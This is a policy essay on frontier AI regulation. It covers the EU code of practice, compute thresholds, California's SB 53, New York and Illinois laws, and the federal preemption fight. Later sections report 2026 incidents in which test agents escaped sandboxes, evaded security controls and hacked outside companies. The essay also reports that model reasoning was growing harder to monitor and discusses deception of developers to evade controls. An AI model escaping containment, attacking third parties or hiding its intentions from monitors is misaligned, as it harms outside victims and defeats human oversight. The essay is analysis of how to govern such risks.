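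NIST took about 18 months to get from its first request for information to a final text, which imposes no duties. The EU's experts wrote a code with legal consequences in a little over nine months, but they had to hurry the consultations to do it. The second comment period ran over Christmas, which may prevent a charity with two employees from responding but is only inconvenient for a company with a policy department.

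Counting participants understates the influence of model developers on the EU's code of practice. IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* complained that developers made up only about 4 percent of participants, although they had the expertise and would have to follow the code. But 4 percent of 1,000 is about 40 organizations, and the drafters expected only five to 15 companies to face the strictest duties. Those companies also had their own workshop, could pay staff to follow every draft, and could refuse to sign the result. A government that wants a fairer process could publish the changes each company requested and pay for small organizations to take part.

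### Where standards lag behind

Late technical standards can delay a law. The AI Act also has rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and companies need technical standards to comply with them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the European Commission proposed delaying these rules partly because the standards were not ready. The EU has since postponed most of the rules to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

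A standard for frontier models may rely on methods that stop working, even if it is published on time. The EU code gives outside evaluators access to a model's chain of thought, where available, because this text can reveal an intention to cheat or deceive. But in November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. If a model's written reasoning no longer reflects what it is doing, evaluators could miss such an intention even with all the access the code requires. The code partly addresses this by saying that companies should tell the AI Office about changes that make safeguards harder to assess. Its drafters also suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases, which seems too slow for its testing requirements.

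### Spotting a standard that nobody can fail

A quick way to judge a standard is to imagine a careless company and look for the sentence it would break. Some warning signs are easy to find:

- The company sets its own limit and can change it after seeing the test results.
- The important duties depend on words such as "appropriate", "reasonable" or "where feasible", with no examples of what would fall short.
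- The company can comply by having a policy, whether or not the policy works.
- Nobody outside the company sees the evidence.
- No result would delay or stop a release.

Suppose a developer's model takes over eight of the ten practice networks, and the developer declares the risk acceptable because it has set its own limit at nine. The developer could still follow NIST's framework and claim to meet Australia's ten guardrails. Under the EU code, it would have to justify the limit to the AI Office, which could reject its reasoning as inadequate, but they might argue for months about what "acceptable" means. If the same developer reported a serious cybersecurity breach nine days after learning of it, without an exceptional excuse, the AI Office could show from the dates alone that the developer had broken the code.

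## Deciding which developers are covered

Even a standard with firm deadlines has no effect on a developer the law doesn't cover. But if a legislature applied every duty to everyone who trains a model, a student who trained a small one for a thesis would have to write a safety framework. Most regulatory frameworks avoid this with a threshold, a rule that decides who has a duty by comparing a measured quantity with a set value. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues give the example of American banks, which the Federal Reserve supervises more closely once they hold $250 billion in assets.

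Any threshold is a little arbitrary, because risk rises gradually rather than jumping at the legal limit. Legislators care about what a model can do, but they usually base the threshold on the amount of computation used to train it, because that is easier to measure.

### What to measure

The California report describes four kinds of threshold, based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's abilities or its impact in use.

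Properties of the developer, such as revenue or number of employees, show whether a company can afford to comply, and the company knows them before it trains a model. But they are a poor guide to danger. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build a very influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by headcount. A large retailer that is only experimenting with AI could meet the same threshold. A developer might avoid it by moving its AI work into a separate small company, unless the law counts affiliates. Inflation also makes a fixed dollar threshold outdated.

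Governments can decide which developers to cover by setting a limit on the resources used to train a model, measured in money, data, energy or, most often, computation. This identifies the most ambitious projects, and developers can estimate the figure in advance because they have to budget for training. Companies that run data centers may be able to check it. However, a developer can stay under the limit by building on somebody else's model, and the limit becomes outdated as training methods improve.

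A model's measured abilities are the criterion most closely tied to the danger of misuse. A legislature could cover any model that finds software flaws as well as a professional does. But those abilities can't be measured until the model exists, which is too late for a duty to handle the training data carefully. A developer could also avoid being covered by testing half-heartedly, and a test stops being useful once every new model passes it. American law can limit lead in children's products to 100 parts per million because laboratories agree on how to measure lead, but they have no comparable agreement on how to measure AI abilities.

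A threshold based on impact in use can account for the harm that can follow when many people depend on one model. The EU's Digital Services Act takes this approach to online platforms, placing extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Impact can be measured only after release, so this kind of threshold misses models that a company uses internally. Developers of open-weight models may not know how many users they have, and other companies could divide their users among several products to stay below the threshold. Impact also depends on what people use the software for, which user numbers don't measure. Software that helps a few judges set bail may matter more than a game with a million players.

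Someone other than the developer should be able to check whichever number the law uses. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that if companies alone decide whether a law applies to them, many may do nothing.

### Counting computation

Laws on frontier AI mostly count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single pieces of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers use a simple estimate for an ordinary language model:

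training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more.

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

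6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well under half of California's 10^26. To reach California's threshold with the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens. The model is only an old example, and such estimates have since become a worse guide to what a model can do.

Many developers now use a lot of computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. The formula leaves out this computation when it is applied to the original training text. If Meta had also used twice the original amount of computation for reinforcement learning, the total would have been about 1.1 × 10^26, enough to cross California's threshold without adding any parameters.

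Models can also give better answers if they work on a problem for longer. This uses more computation per question but adds nothing to the training total. Two models with the same training computation can therefore differ greatly in what they can do for a user who is willing to pay for the extra computation.

Distillation is harder for legislators to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and the student can acquire much of the teacher's ability. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take only about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the EU's threshold.

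The law firm Orrick notes in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, because more of them can afford 10^26 operations. Better training methods have the opposite effect, because a developer can reach the same ability with less computation. If better methods halved the computation needed every year, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take a quarter of that two years later and fall below California's threshold.

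### Three laws compared

The table follows the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the amended RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the EU's rule in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The EU column covers only models with "systemic risk" because developers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties.

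| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that the model qualifies |
| Revenue test | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates, for a "large frontier developer" | Same | None |
| Other ways to qualify | None | None | Tests show high-impact capabilities, or the European Commission designates the model |
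| Exceptions | Frontier developers below the revenue limit have fewer duties | Same, plus academic research at accredited New York colleges and the state's Empire AI consortium | A provider can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk |
| Who can change the numbers | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | The legislature; a state office may recommend changes yearly from 2028 | The European Commission, without a new law |

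Both state laws count the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. They also cover a developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

Illinois adopted a third state law in July 2026. Its scope is very similar to that of the other two, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), and it also uses a $500 million revenue test.

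### Who escapes in California and New York

Very few companies meet both state tests. When a draft of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, *SB 53 FAQs* reported only two known developers that qualified. Legislators had added the threshold to protect startups and later raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

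The revenue test produces some odd results. A startup that raised $2 billion from investors but had not sold anything would have no revenue, so it would not count as a "large" developer however dangerous its model was. A company whose revenue jumped from $400 million to $5 billion would not become one until the next calendar year. *More on SB 53* points out that the test also counts all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from AI.

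The first version of New York's bill would have handled the startup better. It covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such training, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It also had a separate clause for distilled models. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The shared definition makes compliance easier but leaves both states with the same gaps.

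Coverage is less clear when one company modifies another's model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service and the law counted the computation Alibaba used to train it, Airbnb might become a frontier developer. If the law counted only the fine-tuning, a company such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could fine-tune a very capable open-weight model and face no duties. Airbnb also might not know whether it exceeded the threshold, because Alibaba had not disclosed Qwen's training computation.

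SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. This suggests that only a company's own training counts, in which case Airbnb and Cursor would probably not be covered. Curl proposes counting all the computation but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exclude Airbnb, though companies would then dispute what counts as "substantial".

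Curl also warns that a developer could train a large teacher model and release only a smaller student. The developer would still have duties under SB 53 because the teacher would be a frontier model, but the law might not require a transparency report on the student, the only model the public could use. A different company that trained a student on the teacher's answers could avoid the law's duties completely.

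The largest gap in SB 53 is that it leaves out specialized models. Newsom cited the same gap when he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 covers only general-purpose models, so a system built solely to design proteins would be exempt no matter how much computation the developer used. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in the future and require more legislation.

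### The EU's wider net

The EU threshold is a tenth of California's and has no revenue test, so it covers many more developers. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the AI Act may also cover models that a company never releases to the public.

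A provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it has met it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider can then try to show, based on the model's abilities, that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, which is sensible because it knows the most about its model.

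The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can consider the model's size, training data, energy use, test results and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. This lets the EU deal with a powerful distilled model, provided officials notice it.

### Keeping the numbers current

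An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced this power with annual advice from the Department of Technology, whose first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited public comments until 1 June 2026. The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These are close to the practical criteria in the California report, so the experts influenced how the state will revise its thresholds even where legislators ignored their advice on the original thresholds.

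The department's advice takes effect only if the legislature passes a bill. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed the choice of which companies to cover among the important decisions facing California. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules, but it probably cannot change the 10^26 and $500 million figures either, because they are in the statute.

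The European Commission can move faster, and the AI Act requires it to update the threshold when necessary. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had asked for an update but the Commission had not committed to one. In late July, the official text still set the threshold at 10^25. Keeping it unchanged makes the law more predictable for companies, but the AI Office's small evaluation team may spend its time on models no longer close to the frontier.

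### One number or several

A single computation threshold has advantages over a capability threshold. A developer can find out whether it is covered before it spends money on training, and the calculation doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what is dangerous. Under a capability threshold, companies can dispute the choice of test, the prompts and the grading for months, and a developer can't learn whether it has to test its model until it has tested it.

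But computation doesn't account for how people will use a model, and methods that make it a less reliable measure of ability are now routine. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using it alone. They suggest it may work best as an easy first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. People who commented on their draft disagreed about whether to keep computation thresholds, but all accepted that the thresholds have significant flaws.

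Adding a second test helps only if the law combines it with the first in the right way. California's SB 53 counts a developer as large only if it passes the computation test *and* the revenue test, so the second test can only shrink the group. The EU covers a model if it passes the computation test *or* has dangerous abilities by another measure, which can catch models the first test misses. SB 53 follows the advice not to rely on computation alone, but its second test is a general measure of company size, which the California group had specifically cautioned against. The EU's design is better for safety, although it requires officials to use more judgment and leaves companies less certain.

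### Choosing by the aim of the duty

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with what a duty is meant to achieve. A workable rule is to use the quantity closest to the harm that someone can measure before the duty has to begin. Different duties in the same law may then need different thresholds:

- For security during training, use planned computation, since the model has no abilities to test and no users yet.
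- For safeguards against weapons or hacking, use test results. A low computation threshold can decide which general-purpose developers must run the tests, but specialized biology models need a separate rule.
- For harm from widespread dependence, use the number of users and what they use the model for.
- For incident reports, set the threshold very low or do without one. A small company has little to file unless something goes wrong.
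- For audits and long reports, a revenue test can spare small companies the expense. It should not excuse a company from adding safeguards to a model that has already shown a dangerous ability.

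## Turning expert advice into binding law

An expert panel can recommend a threshold, a test or a reporting duty, but companies can ignore the recommendation until a government gives it legal force. A government can do this in several ways, some of which don't require a new statute.

### Voluntary and binding measures compared

| | Voluntary measure | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that agree to | Every company the law covers, including those that object |
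| What happens after a breach | Bad publicity, and perhaps a lawsuit if the company misled people | Fines or court orders |
| Speed of change | Days or weeks | Months or years, unless a regulator can update the details |
| Access to information | Whatever the company agrees to share | Whatever the law lets officials demand |
| Democratic authority | Officials, experts or companies write it, and nobody has to vote | Elected legislators vote on it, and courts can review it |

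Companies can change voluntary safety frameworks quickly, which is an advantage only if the changes are improvements. A company can also weaken its framework the week before a launch.

Binding rules don't always give officials better information. Under SB 53, California receives only summaries of large developers' internal risk assessments, while METR saw far more in its voluntary review of four companies. But a company with something to hide would probably not have joined that review.

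### How advice gains legal force

The most direct way to make expert advice binding is to pass a statute. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that the expert group "has recommended sound principles". A legislature can also impose a general duty and let companies show compliance by following a code, as the EU did.

A statute can also refer to a standard written by others, as Texas did with NIST's framework. SB 53 does this in an unusual way, by giving developers the option to follow an equivalent federal standard on incident reporting. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates SB 53, so federal guidance with no penalties of its own could become enforceable in California.

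Governments can also write safety standards into their purchasing contracts, and a supplier that ignores them may lose the work. This has no effect on developers that don't sell to the government. Federal contracts can also weaken a state's rules, since SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

Consumer-protection law can penalize a company for breaking its own promises. In 2012 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. An AI developer that publishes a safety framework and ignores it runs a similar risk, but the FTC would have to show that the false promise was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. SB 53 removes the need for that proof by making a large developer's failure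 to follow its framework a violation in itself.

Expert advice can also matter after somebody has been hurt, because a court deciding a negligence case can use a respected report or common industry practice to judge whether the defendant took reasonable care. Following common practice is not a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to hear the forecast. Radios were not yet standard on tugs, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

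SB 53, unlike the vetoed SB 1047, imposes no general duty to take reasonable care. An injured person also cannot sue under it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* therefore overstates the law when it describes the catastrophic risk standard as a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. But SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, and its findings state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". A victim could still sue for ordinary negligence and use the developer's own framework, or a more careful competitor's, as evidence.

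### From the expert report to SB 53

SB 53 was California Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. The version that the state Senate passed by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025 protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. In July, three weeks after the California experts published their final report, Wiener added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents.

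Supporters and opponents of the bill both cited the experts' report. The bill's sponsors matched four of the report's recommendations to clauses in the bill, according to a Senate floor analysis. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations quoted the report's warning against thresholds based on company size, and argued that a small company could build a dangerous model. Anthropic supported the bill and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

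The table begins with the July version, including amendments that Wiener accepted later in the summer.

| What the California report advised | What SB 53 first proposed | What Newsom signed in September 2025 | What the final law weakened or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish risks, safeguards and the reasons for judging a model safe | Publish a safety plan, assessment results, and the reasons for releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarize assessments and results | Detailed results, and reasons for a risky release |
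| Disclose outside testers' time, access and freedom to publish | Disclose all of these, and whether the testers were independent | Disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part | Details that would show whether the testing was serious |
| Use independent assessment, and protect good-faith researchers | Yearly audits from 2030 | No duty to have an audit | Audits; neither version had a safe harbor for researchers |
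| Oversee internal testing as well as released models | Publish assessments of risks from internal use | Send confidential summaries to the state | Public access |
| Consider protecting people who report dangerous but legal conduct | Protect employees, and contractors who work on catastrophic risk | Protect employees responsible for the risk of safety incidents | Contractors and most other staff |
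| Begin with a narrow definition of an incident, and let agencies widen it | Count any theft of a model's weights | Count a theft only if it causes death or injury | Thefts that have not yet hurt anyone |
| Do not rely on computation alone, and keep thresholds up to date | 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue; attorney general can change the definition | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue for the full duties; only the legislature can change the definition | Full duties for companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million; the attorney general's power |
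| Disclose sources of training data and downstream use | No such duty | No such duty | Both, from the start |
| No advice on the size of fines | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million per violation | Nine-tenths of the maximum fine |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that legislators made many of these cuts to satisfy opponents, but the Chamber and its allies still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. The concessions may have done more to secure Newsom's signature than to win over the industry.

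The final law is stronger than the July text in a few places. The July text required developers to write, implement and publish a safety plan, and the final law also requires them to "comply with" it. Smaller frontier developers, which the $100 million revenue test would have exempted, must now report serious incidents and publish a basic transparency report.

The Senate approved the final version of SB 53 on 13 September 2025 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 1047 would have imposed most of its duties before training or release, while SB 53 applies mainly when a company releases a model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that legislators in other states also focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly in response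 to the fight over SB 1047.

### Who can punish a developer, and how much

Only California's attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or if it makes a prohibited false statement. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, depending on its severity.

A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, and 0.01 percent for one that makes $10 billion. The EU could fine the larger company up to 3 percent, or $300 million. A $1 million fine is unlikely to deter a company that would earn tens of millions of dollars by releasing a model a month early. The attorney general might find several violations in one release, but the statute does not explain how to count them.

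SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid a serious incident would break the law but face no fine under it. The law also gives the state no power to delay a dangerous release. Its main effect on a careless company may therefore be to embarrass it, or to help someone who sues it on other grounds.

The Chamber and its allies worried instead that a company could owe $1 million for "a possible paperwork error". They asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could impose a penalty. That delay would be fair for a missing web link, but not for a concealed incident or a false statement about a model's safety. Legislators could allow a correction period for minor errors and raise the maximum fine for deliberate violations.

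Enforcement also costs money. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited estimates that the Office of Emergency Services might need funding in the low millions of dollars a year, and that new enforcement staff at the Department of Justice could cost at least a few hundred thousand dollars. These sums are small for a state of California's size, but a few lawyers would struggle to take on several of the world's richest companies at once.

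### What New York and Illinois copied and changed

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought the act close to California's SB 53. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this a remarkably rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect". Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
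|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | No duty | No duty | Large developers must have them |
| Whistleblower protection in the same law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |
| New city or county rules on frontier AI safety | State law blocks them | Law is silent | State law blocks them |

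New York removed or weakened major parts of its RAISE Act to match California. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version of the act that included independent audits, whistleblower protection, and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law has no audits or whistleblower rules, and its fines are much lower. But New York did create an oversight office that can write rules. Both New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them.

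Illinois's main addition is the audit. Its whistleblower protections mostly copy California's SB 53, which already requires large developers to accept anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the employee. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mistakenly cites these two requirements as reasons Illinois's protection is better than California's.

A company covered by all three laws will have to meet the shortest deadline and pay for the Illinois audit. The trade associations that got audits removed from SB 53 may therefore have gained little, though California officials may not see the Illinois auditors' findings. Developers can comply with one set of state rules much more easily than with fifty, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis for a national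 standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism".

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and cites similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for the laws' basic design, but it does not justify such low fines.

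### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models and protect unreleased weights from theft. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues checked the companies' public disclosures against a detailed scoring guide in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

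The study shows that outsiders often can't tell whether these companies kept their promises. It does not prove that the companies broke them, because a company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would also score zero. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was one of the study's researchers, so the study is not fully independent support for the report's advice on transparency.

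The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, had outside experts grade eight companies for its winter 2025 *AI Safety Index*. None got higher than a C+. The grades cover safety practices in general, including some the companies never promised, so they are weaker evidence of whether companies broke their promises.

Companies and their critics can easily disagree about whether a vague promise was kept. In March 2025 Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published a model card, a document describing the model and its tests. Critics accused Google of breaking a safety pledge, but Google described the early version as experimental. SB 53 now requires a report at release, but it exempts releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a company might still argue that an early version is experimental.

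Competition could also weaken voluntary promises. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic warned that without a law, developers could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety programs. A year later, Anthropic broke no law when it bypassed Britain's AI Security Institute with Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Australia and Britain

Australia proposed ten mandatory AI guardrails in September 2024 and seemed likely to regulate before most other countries. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the plan until officials had checked whether existing laws already covered harms from AI. That December the government published a National AI Plan that relied instead on existing laws, voluntary guidance and a new AI safety institute.

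Relying on existing law is reasonable for many everyday uses of AI. An employer that discriminates against job applicants breaks the law whether or not it uses software to do it, and a second set of rules might only add paperwork. But existing laws mostly deal with harm after it happens. They offer little help in stopping a foreign developer from releasing a model that can attack power grids, and an institute without the power to demand access can only ask to see the model before its release.

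Britain's Labour government took office in 2024 promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. In January 2026, a critic in the House of Lords complained that the government had "stalled" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). The critic was mainly worried about business confidence, because companies had to prepare for potentially heavy rules without knowing what they would be.

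In *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the gaps left by the non-statutory approach. One obvious gap is that no law requires companies to submit models to Britain's government testers, who are among the best in the world. Australia's decision at least gave companies clarity, whereas Britain's promised law has created uncertainty without providing any protection.

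### The federal challenge to state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to stop states from regulating AI in ways his administration considers too burdensome. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. The administration would have to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a new federal law. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. That ruling makes it hard to argue that a state law is invalid just because it affects companies elsewhere.

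Six months after the order, states were increasingly passing AI laws despite the threat, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three frontier laws include the option to follow equivalent federal standards. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) says it is unclear whether this option would protect the laws from a legal challenge.

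Congress has more power to preempt, or displace, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a narrower proposal, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the draft.

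The draft would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people sell and use AI, and apply general laws such as those on fraud. In return, the federal government would adopt much of what the three states require, and in some ways go further. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws:

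- Large developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization within a year, and every six months after that. It would check whether their safeguards were adequate, as well as whether they had complied.
- Developers would have to report some critical safety incidents even if nobody had suffered harm. But the draft leaves out incidents in which a model deceives its developer, which California covers.
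- Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that hid an incident for 30 days could owe $30 million.
- Frontier developers with revenue of $50 million or less would have no duties under the frontier rules, however powerful their models were.

The distinction between development and use would be hard to apply. A state rule about how a chatbot speaks to children concerns use, but a company might have to retrain the model to obey it. SB 53 also mixes the two, covering both risks during internal use and reports at release. Courts could spend much of the three years deciding which clauses remained in force.

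Even so, replacing state duties with federal ones could be good for safety. Twice-yearly audits by licensed organizations would be much stronger than anything in SB 53. But Congress would need to start the federal duties before blocking the state ones. Otherwise, developers could go up to a year without any required audit, since the Illinois requirement would be blocked too.

The draft's prospects are uncertain. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. By September 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law.

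### Should the rules be binding?

The best argument for keeping guardrails voluntary is that nobody yet knows which rules work. A legislature that wrote a test that is popular today into law might force companies to keep running it after models had learned to recognize it. Companies may also share more with outsiders if they can't be fined for admitting a problem. Since only a few companies build frontier models, officials can call each of them directly when a new danger appears, without waiting for a vote.

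The best case for binding rules is that voluntary ones work worst on the companies that most need them. A careful developer may keep its promises, but it bears costs that a careless competitor avoids. A law applies to both, even after a company changes its chief executive or runs short of money. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues add that SB 53 can produce evidence for future policy.

Governments have a stronger case for requiring companies to disclose information, report incidents and keep their published promises than for leaving these duties voluntary. The duties will not become outdated when the next model appears, and a company has the strongest reason to skip them when it has bad news. Specific tests and performance limits go out of date much faster, so a government can first try them out as voluntary standards, then let a regulator require the ones that work and replace them when they stop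 working.

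## Revising the rules after the incidents of 2026

Before a government replaces a rule that has stopped working, it should find out why the rule failed. An accident alone doesn't prove that a rule failed, because the rule may have had nothing to do with it. Four questions help:

1. What did the people who wrote the rule want it to achieve? A reporting duty, for example, can't prevent the first accident, but it can help people prevent the next one.
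2. Did the rule apply to the company and the event?
3. Did the company follow it?
4. Could following it have changed the outcome?

The right repair depends on why the rule didn't prevent the accident. Legislators can widen a rule that didn't apply, and they can fund inspections or raise fines if companies ignored one that did. If a company followed the rule and the accident happened anyway, stricter enforcement won't help, so legislators need a different rule.

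### The incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) said that hundreds of agents had coordinated and got around security controls. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute also ran tests that summer in which models acted against real outsiders.

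In his September order, the Governor of California referred to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. He added that some agents had worked undetected for months to hack other companies, and that individuals had apparently tried to use AI products to make biological weapons. The weapons attempts need a different remedy, because better isolation of test computers might keep an agent off the internet but would not stop a person from asking a released model for help with a weapon.

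### Why SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI attack

According to Pho, the state said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and a break-in at an AI company will usually cause none of these.

The fourth category, a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, comes closer. But the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and a company and a regulator could easily disagree about whether it does.

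Reporting was only one of SB 53's guardrails, and the four questions give different answers for the others:

| Guardrail and purpose | Did it apply to the attack? | Did OpenAI follow it? | Could it have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, to help prevent a repeat | No, according to the state | It had no duty to report | It could not have stopped the attack, but other developers might have looked for similar incidents sooner |
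| Safety framework, to make a developer plan for severe risks | Yes, if the framework dealt with this kind of test | Hard to know, since the law requires no outside check | Perhaps, if the framework required strict isolation of tests |
| Confidential risk summaries, to tell the state about dangers from internal use | Yes, for catastrophic risks | The public can't tell | Probably not, since the state could not order a change |
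| Whistleblower protection, to reveal hidden dangers | Only for staff responsible for safety incidents | Relevant only if somebody spoke up | Perhaps, if an employee had noticed the weakness beforehand |

The answers in the second column are mostly guesswork, which is a weakness of the law. In November 2025, eight months before the attack, ARI warned that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions to learn whether companies were complying.

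Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The reporting rule failed by that standard because it did not require a report to California on one of the year's most important AI accidents. Evidence emerged anyway because OpenAI disclosed the attack and let outsiders review it, but a more secretive company might not have.

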